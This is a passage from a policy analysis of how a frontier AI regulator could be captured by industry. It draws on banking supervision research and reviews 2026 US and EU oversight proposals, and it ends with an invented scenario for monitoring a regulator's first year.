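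*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Ratings run from 1, for a sound bank, to 5. The researchers estimated that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades, and 69 percent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

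After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital against losses, but their lending grew just as fast. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that they expected those examiners to be strict.

What happened to the banks later makes it less likely that the federal examiners were simply too strict. Banks were 40 percent more likely to end up on the regulators' list of problem banks when the gap between their federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues do not call these links causal, since nobody assigned lenient regulators to states at random.

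They considered three explanations for the states' leniency:

- **The local economy.** State officials may hesitate to crack down on a bank when jobs are scarce. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened the gap between federal and state ratings by around 50 percent, the largest effect in the study.
- **Lack of skill.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.
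- **Corruption.** States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient. Nor were states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance. Their examiners were actually stricter, perhaps because banks prefer to hire capable people.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states, but in the 2013 version they found "no support" for corruption, including revolving doors. Their revolving-door test is also fairly crude. It counts how many of a state's examiners moved into finance, using career histories the examiners had posted online, so it could miss an examiner who went easy on the one bank she hoped to join. State regulators were also more lenient toward larger banks, which pay them higher fees. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand,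 so the leniency fits all three explanations.

Before state and federal regulators began taking turns, both oversaw each bank all the time. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that switched to alternating regulators with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision hadn't changed. After the switch, ratings became more generous and banks reported fewer bad loans. Having two regulators evidently worked better when a bank had to satisfy both at once, whereas under rotation a bank that had done badly could hope for a more lenient examiner the next year.

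### When companies can choose their supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated Washington Mutual, oversaw thrifts, banks that mainly lend for homes. Other federal agencies oversaw other kinds of bank, and a bank could change agencies by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision this way in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, explain that one of Countrywide's previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely, and another disliked a kind of mortgage that let borrowers put off paying some of the interest.

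A company needed approval from only one of these agencies, whereas in Laffont and Martimort's model all the regulators had to agree. Having more agencies therefore gave a company more chances to find a lenient one. The thrift office and the national bank regulator were also funded by fees from the banks they supervised, which gave both a reason to be lenient.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011 and moved supervision of most of its thrifts to the national bank regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that the new supervisors were stricter. They made thrifts admit more losses on bad loans and more often required better risk management in formal agreements. More directors and executives left the thrifts.

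Banks that the former thrift office once oversaw increased their small-business lending under stricter supervision, by roughly 10 percent compared with other banks in the same counties. The increase came mostly from banks with plenty of capital, especially those that had replaced directors or executives. Banks with less capital lent less. Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors forced the stronger banks to fix old weaknesses in their management, which made them better at judging borrowers. They found no sign that the extra loans were riskier.

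The change came soon after a housing crisis that had hit thrifts particularly hard, so some of the increase may have been recovery. Granja and Leuz tested several such explanations and still found an increase. Their study is decent evidence that a stricter regulator doesn't always reduce useful activity, though an AI developer is a very different business from a small mortgage bank.

Abolishing one lenient regulator doesn't stop companies from looking for another. Agarwal and colleagues cite reports that many small banks moved to state charters after the thrift office closed. That office had itself replaced an agency that oversaw thrifts before their crisis in the 1980s. If Congress creates more than one AI regulator, it should decide which developers each one covers and bar them from switching.

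### A central supervisor in Europe

In 2014 the euro area moved supervision of its largest banks from national authorities to a central supervisor run by the European Central Bank. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared banks that had lent to the same companies. Banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital against these loans than banks still under national supervisors. The national supervisors had been treating larger banks more favourably, and the central supervisor stopped this.

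But the central supervisor knew less about the banks, and the banks' own risk models became less informative. Some especially risky lending moved to smaller banks, which still answered to national supervisors. Companies that relied on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employment, unlike the American small businesses that gained from stricter supervision. *Supranational supervision* therefore supports both sides of the argument about splitting, because a more distant regulator is better protected from local favouritism but has less information.

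An AI regulator that covered only the largest developers could cause a similar shift. If the regulator made them drop a dangerous kind of model, a smaller company just below the size threshold might build one instead. The threshold should therefore depend partly on what a model can do, not only on the company's size.

### Control by politicians

A developer that couldn't persuade a regulator's staff might still persuade the president. The president normally chooses the regulator's head, usually with the Senate's consent, and can pick someone who shares the industry's views or leave the post empty. The power to fire the head can affect decisions even when nobody uses it, because an official who knows she would be fired for blocking a model may let it through. Politicians can also deprive a regulator of money, even if its budget is protected, as the consumer bureau's is.

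Political control is not always capture, since voters may have elected a president to regulate lightly. It is much closer to capture if the president uses the regulator to reward donors or punish critics.

For more than a century, Congress tried to limit the president's control over regulators by creating commissions whose members the president could fire only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, and it overruled the 1935 decision on which such commissions had relied. The ruling directly covers only that commission but probably reaches dozens of others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In the Court's view, an agency uses executive power,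 which the president must control, when it writes binding rules for companies, sues them or judges cases against them. An AI regulator that could block models would almost certainly be using executive power.

President Trump had tried to remove a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements (Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. The Court also left open whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency head, who might include a chief of testing.

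The main bills in Congress would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, where the president could have fired its head even before *Slaughter*. That decision mostly rules out the obvious alternative, an independent commission. It is debatable how much protection a commission would have given, since the Civil Aeronautics Board was independent and was still captured. In a model by Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003), independence makes it harder for the politicians in power to deter capture, but keeps policy steadier when the government changes.

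Congress can still make political control harder to abuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. For example, a five-member commission with three members from the president's party might need four votes for any decision. But the president could now fire the other two. The law would therefore have to require four votes however many members were left, so that firing two would leave the commission unable to act.

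Paralysis would help the developers if they could release any model the commission didn't object to, because they would then be free of regulation. If they needed its approval instead, every release would stop, and they would have a strong reason to lobby against the firings. But requiring approval would also let a president freeze the whole industry, so the rule would need a backup, such as letting a court approve a release.

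### The June 2026 release restrictions

In June 2026 the US government began deciding when companies could release frontier models, although Congress had passed no law setting up such a system. An executive order on June 2 called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the models and said that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. Just Security pointed out that compulsory licensing would have needed statutory authority, which the order did not invoke.

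Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the public lost access to both models. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

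The government may have had good reasons for the order. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually capable at hacking, and the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But the administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Either motive, or a mixture of the two, would explain the order.

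We can't settle this with the three-part test for capture, because the test starts with a benchmark and the government has not published one. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but it was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The campaign group Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic more harshly than their own rules required, or OpenAI more gently.

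Informal bargaining can help developers as well as hurt them. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. A well-connected company might willingly offer some, such as a discounted government contract, in return for a faster release than its competitors get. A company that felt wronged could sue, but it would have to think about how the same officials would treat its next model.

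Sometimes the government will need to stop a release quickly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. For instance, the regulator might have to give written reasons within three days of an emergency order, which would expire after 30 days unless the regulator proved its case. Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to get around the new procedure, or the private bargaining could continue under another law.

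### One regulator, two, or one in each country

Nobody seems to have compared these structures for AI, so the case for each has to rest on theory and on banking.

| Structure | How a developer could get a dangerous model released | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One federal agency | Win over the agency, or the president who controls it | One failure is enough |
| Federal and state regulators that can each block a model | Win over both, or get Congress to override the states | Fewer experts each, and conflicting demands |
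| Federal and state regulators that take turns, or that developers can choose between | Wait for the lenient one, or choose it | Leniency spreads |
| Separate national regulators | Win over the regulator in each country where it wants to release the model | Each may leave expensive tests to the others |

In the earlier illustrative estimate, a single federal regulator had about a 12 percent chance of strong capture over ten years. If a second regulator could also block models, and developers strongly captured it in half of the cases where they captured the first, the chance that they strongly captured both would be about 6 percent. But if splitting the experts between the two regulators raised each one's chance of strong capture to 20 percent, the chance for both would be 10 percent, and most of the benefit would be lost. A second regulator would also make entry-barrier capture easier, because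 a company that wanted to keep out a competitor would need only one of the two to block the competitor's models.

One well-staffed federal agency therefore looks better than two half-sized ones. States can still provide a useful check without duplicating its laboratory. They could receive its test results, investigate incidents, and go to court if it ignored a danger, much as they already plan to receive developers' audits. The banking evidence suggests some states would be more willing to do this than others. California has most of the leading developers and would lose the most from a crackdown during a recession, so states with fewer AI jobs might oversee the agency better.

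National governments have the same problem on a larger scale, because the United States gains more from its AI companies than most countries do, but an engineered epidemic would harm them all. Beck and Wagner, in *Supranational Supervision*, argue that countries should share a bank supervisor when one country's failures would badly hurt others and when the countries are similar. For frontier AI, the shared harm favors a common regulator, but the differences between countries weigh against one. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, a theoretical paper, finds that separate national supervisors monitor international banks too little because they fail to coordinate. A shared supervisor monitors them more, but some banks respond by expanding abroad differently or not at all.

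The United States and China are unlikely to share a regulator soon. In the meantime, American, British and European testers could exchange results and divide up the most expensive tests, as the American and British institutes did when they jointly tested models in 2024. Each government should still decide for itself whether to allow a model's release. If the American regulator approved a model and the European one refused it, the developer would have to explain the difference in public, and the American regulator might have to as well.

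## Judging the current proposals and monitoring for capture

As of December 2026, there are four main designs for overseeing frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body funded mostly by industry. The White House has an accord under which companies police themselves. Some members of Congress want a new agency, and the European Union has its AI Office. Each design lacks some of the safeguards against capture, and only the AI Office has legal powers over developers.

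### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

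The proposal is strongest on information. Hassabis wants the body to have enough money to hire leading experts and run large tests. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Hassabis's proposal is weaker on how the system would become mandatory, because it does not say who would decide that the tests were ready. If developers had enough votes on the board, they could keep the system voluntary for years by asking for one more round of improvements. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar criticism and asked for a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Congress could solve this by writing a date for the switch into the law.

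Under Hassabis's wording, the 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before releasing it. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be much better. A model that a company used only internally might never reach the testers.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, licenses brokers, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. The firms pay for it, mainly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so a firm can't stop paying without leaving the business. If an AI body were voluntary, a company could stop contributing and still develop AI.

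Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually change how the board votes. On a board with eight public and seven industry members, one public member who hoped for a job in the industry could give the companies a majority. Hassabis does not promise a public majority.

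The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can suspend or revoke its registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that wanted to block a model might likewise have to wait for a government agency to agree.

The choice of overseeing agency is not settled. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a body under the SEC, but by September the Treasury wanted one that reported to a Treasury official. Congress has more than one model to copy. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a body that sets reliability standards for the power grid, contrary to Kahn's claim that only the SEC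 has explicit legal authority to oversee such bodies.

### How well FINRA works

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year it had this power, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding fault, and a new procedure can take more than a year to produce results. Even so, a regulator should have to explain why it has not used a new power.

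Academic research partly supports the critics. In 2019 Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob later found that brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to delete complaints from their public records were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened its rules on deletions in 2023.

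FINRA's defenders can point out that both studies relied on records that FINRA publishes, and that the SEC, the public agency that oversees it, has also failed badly. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud. In 2010 the SEC's inspector general found that SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997. FINRA's record shows that an industry-funded regulator can do useful work and still be too lenient. We can't tell from it whether a government regulator would have been stricter, because nobody seems to have compared FINRA with a public agency doing the same job.

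FINRA is also only loosely comparable to an AI body. It has thousands of members and rarely depends on any single firm, whereas an AI body would depend on about five firms. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret. An AI body's most important findings might be classified, which would make leniency much harder for outsiders to notice.

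The proposal's supporters include the heads of Microsoft AI, Microsoft, Block and Box. Their support suggests that they do not expect the body to hurt them much. It is not evidence of bad intent, since an honest company might also prefer this design.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the president called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend), give its safety staff enough authority, and get independent assessments. An independent committee of the company's board would review reports on how well the controls were working.

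President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Reuters reported in December that a White House task force would set minimum standards for the internal controls by January 31, 2027. The standards could make the promises more specific, but a company that broke a promise would still face no penalty under the accord.

The accord asks for useful things, and it took effect without action by Congress. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it a start. In a Cato Institute article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. The board committees could also do some good if their members were willing to contradict the chief executive. OpenAI's experience is discouraging. In 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive,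 Sam Altman, and within a week he was back and most of the board had left.

Researchers scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to check, and the accord does little to change that.

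### An agency created by Congress

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block dangerous models from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Several plans in Congress are similar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The House's FRONTIER Act would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

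None of these is close to becoming law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked another safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner.

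This design's main advantage is the power to block a model from the start. But an office in the Commerce Department would normally have an annual appropriation, ordinary ethics rules and a head the president can fire. A bill would have to change each explicitly.

The department's existing testing centre shows how fragile such an office can be. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to run the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, apparently as the centre was losing influence to other parts of the government. A published rule that kept recruits away from their former employer's models, whichever developer that was, would have been a better safeguard against capture than keeping out one former Anthropic employee.

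### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence. In the AI Act, "AI Office" means the Commission, which also imposes the fines. The office's funding comes from the EU budget, so no developer can withhold it.

The act gives outsiders some ways to challenge the office. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the office does not have to act on it. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, while someone who thinks the office was too lenient would find it much harder to bring a case. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer does not choose them.

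The office also has conflicting duties. It belongs to a Commission department that promotes European AI, and some of its own units support research and investment. It started out close to the industry. While independent experts were drafting the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the act, developers had separate workshops with those experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that other participants had much less access. The workshops may have been a sensible way to get technical information, and showing capture would require evidence that they made the code worse for the public.

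The act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the office has enough powers and resources. The deadline is useful, but the Commission will be assessing its own office.

### The four designs compared

The table scores each design on the safeguards from the earlier sections. Each cell ends with a rating of the evidence that the version of the safeguard described there limits industry influence. Where a design lacks the safeguard, the rating is for the evidence that having it would help. "Strong" means a good experiment, "fair" means careful studies with some gaps, and "weak" means case histories or theory. None of the evidence is about AI. The entries for the agency are based on the assumption that ordinary federal rules apply unless a bill changes them.

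| Safeguard | Standards body | White House Accord | Agency in Commerce | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Absent: industry money, with no duty to pay. Weak | Absent: no regulator to fund. Weak | Promised: public money that Congress can cut. Weak | Present: EU budget. Weak |
| Staffing | Absent: independent board members, but no job rules. Fair | Absent. Fair | Promised: ordinary ethics rules. Fair | Present: ordinary EU staff rules. Weak |
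| Information | Promised: voluntary access at first, own tests later. Fair | Absent: companies monitor themselves. Fair | Promised: power to test and block. Fair | Present: legal access, little used so far. Fair |
| Auditors | Promised: outside auditors, chosen in an unspecified way. Weak | Promised: each company hires its own. Strong evidence against | Promised: licensed auditors. Weak | Present: Commission can appoint experts. Strong for independent choice |
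| Challenge | Absent. Fair | Absent. Fair | Absent: no advocate, and courts mostly help developers. Fair | Present: scientists' alerts. Weak |
| Structure | Promised: federal overseer and mixed board. Weak | Promised: board committee in each company. Weak | Absent: president can fire the head. Weak | Present in part: no single government controls it, but it also promotes AI. Weak |

Adding up the cells would be misleading, because a power to see and block dangerous models matters more than an extra ethics rule. The AI Office has the most safeguards in place, but it has few testers, and some of its safeguards may prove weak in use. The accord offers the least protection because it creates no regulator and lets each company choose its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

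An American agency has the most room to improve, because Congress could add a levy, assigned auditors and a public advocate to any of the pending bills. The standards body could have these too, but only if Congress made membership compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked its auditor could leave.

### Would an agency be a political tool?

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, any federal AI regulator would answer to the president, who could use it against companies he disliked. This is a serious worry, especially after the export controls on Anthropic in June. It also applies to the FINRA model, because the president could pressure the officials who oversee it.

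Gadinis would rather model AI standard-setting on accounting. Accountants' professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and for decades it worked like a club. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the committee became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. For AI, a similar board would write detailed safety standards, and independent auditors would check whether developers met them.

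Political pressure has changed accounting standards, though. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the international board hurriedly changed its rules so that banks could avoid reporting some losses. The American board loosened its rules the following April, three weeks after members of Congress demanded it at a hearing. Banks wanted both changes. A separate board could write good standards for a regulator but could not replace it, because someone would still have to pick the auditors and stop dangerous releases.

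### Is self-regulation capture from the start?

Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said of the Hassabis plan that "self-regulation is not viable" because it makes conflicts of interest inevitable. The independent analyst Carmi Levy called the plan self-serving. On this view, a body that the industry proposed, funds and helps to run is captured from the start, so there is no need to monitor it for signs of capture.

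A conflict of interest is a reason for stronger safeguards, but it does not show that decisions will go against the public. FINRA, for example, has expelled many firms that helped fund it. The critics are closer to the truth about the accord, because no outsider can overrule the companies. But the accord has no regulator for the companies to capture, so its main danger is false assurance.

### Would no regulator be better?

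President Trump has praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. Other opponents of regulation fear that an agency would slow useful products and protect the largest developers. They would rely on existing laws and lawsuits instead, and a court is harder for a company to capture than an agency it deals with every week. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' involvement in a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

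Lawsuits work better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that cost $10 trillion, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of the damage, and a court could do nothing until the harm had happened.

The risk of capture alone probably doesn't justify having no regulator. In the invented example from the first section, a regulator was worth 60 units without capture, 35 with weak capture and −10 with strong capture. Under the middle estimates of risk, 385 of 1,000 regulators would avoid capture, 492 would be weakly captured and 123 would be strongly captured, so the average regulator would be worth about 39 units. That average would fall below zero only if strong capture left the public about 328 units worse off than having no regulator, which is more than five times what an uncaptured regulator is worth.

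That could happen if false assurance led to a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that an honest regulator would do more good than harm, which many opponents doubt. If they are right, the case against a regulator doesn't depend on capture.

### What to publish

A regulator could have every safeguard in the table and still gradually come to favor the developers. Outsiders can notice this early only if the law requires the regulator to publish the right records.

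| Record | What it should include | What should prompt questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Date, people and subject, within two weeks | Decisions often change soon after a private meeting |
| Recusals | Staff with ties to a developer, and any exceptions | Exceptions become routine |
| Staff exits | Old job, new employer and recent cases | Officials join a company soon after approving its model |
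| Overruled evaluators | The testers' advice, the manager's decision and the reasons | Managers nearly always overrule testers to be more lenient |
| Time from finding to action | Days between a written finding and a fix, condition or refusal | One developer's cases take much longer |

*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to organisations that write standards for companies, adds two useful ideas. These organisations should explain how they dealt with each contribution, giving reasons for any they reject, and companies should have no part in choosing the members who do not represent industry. The second would be a good rule for the board that Hassabis proposes.

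Managers could manipulate these figures, most easily by discouraging testers from putting objections in writing, so that none are recorded as overruled. The regulator should also publish how many objections its testers file, and someone outside the regulator should survey the testers anonymously every year. The regulator would need to delay or redact some records for security, but it could still report that managers overruled the testers before an approval without revealing how to make a weapon.

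### A baseline fixed before launch

If the regulator could choose the measures it is judged by after a bad year, it would be tempted to choose flattering ones. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, could instead set the measures and their expected ranges before the regulator opens. It should also record the statutory purpose it will use to judge decisions, so that critics can't change their benchmark either.

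A new agency has no past decisions to compare with, so its first ranges would have to come from the British institute, other safety regulators and the federal reviews that began in June. But outsiders can't use those reviews as a baseline until the president publishes their criteria, which AI policy groups asked him to do in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

Cultural capture needs a different baseline, because officials' standards could weaken without any unusual meetings or departures. Before launch, the regulator's managers could decide 20 invented cases, each with test results and a developer's arguments. Every year they would decide a new set of similar difficulty, mixed with a few of the old cases under different names. If they blocked 12 of the original 20 but only seven three years later, their standards would probably have changed. New scientific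 knowledge could justify that change, so an outside panel should decide the same cases for comparison.

### Repeating decisions and replacing the regulator

Each year an outside team should redo a random sample of the regulator's decisions, using the same model and evidence but without knowing what the regulator decided. The British institute could do some of this work for an American regulator, and a national laboratory could do the rest.

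A small sample can miss a lot. Suppose the regulator makes 20 decisions a year, four of them badly wrong, and the team repeats five. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the four is

1 − C(16, 5) ÷ C(20, 5) ≈ 72%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from n. If only one decision is wrong, the chance is 25 percent. The team should therefore also repeat every decision in which managers overruled their testers, separately from the random sample so that it does not distort the estimated error rate.

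The law should schedule a full review after three years and then every five years. Congress already requires the Government Accountability Office to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. For AI, the reviewers should be able to recommend new leaders, new powers or a new regulator, and Congress should have to vote on their plan within 60 days. An overseer that could revoke a private standards body's status, as the SEC can revoke FINRA's, could hand the work to a successor without a new law.

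The regulator's powers should stay in force while Congress debates its future. An expiry date would let developers get rid of a strict regulator just by blocking its renewal. If Congress replaces the regulator, the old body should keep working until the new one has staff, money and access to the models.

### An invented first year

Suppose the regulator has 60 testers and reviews 20 models in its first year, eight of them from developer A.

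| Measure | Expected range | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of meetings with developers for each hour with anyone else | Up to 4 | 7 |
| Exceptions to recusal rules | Up to 2 | 1 |
| Staff who left for a developer | Up to 6 | 7 |
| Testers' objections that managers overruled | Up to 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Median time from finding to action | Up to 20 days | 31 days |
| Repeated decisions in which the outside team was stricter | Up to 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

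Five of the six measures are outside their ranges, but any one of them could be there by chance. If an average of four people a year left for developers, seven or more would leave in about one year in nine by chance. If each of six unrelated measures had a 10 percent chance of being too high by chance, at least one would be too high in 47 percent of years.

Five measures are much less likely to all change at once by luck, but they are related, so the changes may have a single innocent cause. For example, if the regulator lost seven people and was slow to replace them, its work would slow down too. A new regulator also has to spend many hours explaining its rules to developers.

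Managers overruled all three objections about A's models but only one of the three about other developers' models. If they had picked four of the six objections at random, there would still have been a 20 percent chance (3 in 15) of picking all three of A's. The pattern is a warning sign that justifies reading the files.

Suppose an inspector general does so, while the outside team tests all four models again. The outside team agrees with the managers about one of A's models and the other developer's model, for which the managers had ordered further tests that showed the danger was small. But it finds that the testers were right about A's other two models, which are dangerous. In both of those cases, A had met the manager privately and given her a memo, and her written decision uses the memo's argument without answering the testers.

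The dates then distinguish the two cases. In one, she had drafted the approval a week before she met A, so the meeting cannot explain it. She may have made a mistake or already have shared A's outlook. In the other, her draft would have blocked the model, and she reversed it two days after reading the memo. A had wanted and worked for that result, and probably caused it.

That is good evidence for all three steps of the test for capture, but it covers only one decision, and capture has to be consistent or repeated. The regulator should still act at once by restricting both models until A fixes them, giving A's cases to another manager, and having the outside team check A's five remaining models. If the next year's files contain more reversals like this one, the accusation of capture will be much stronger.
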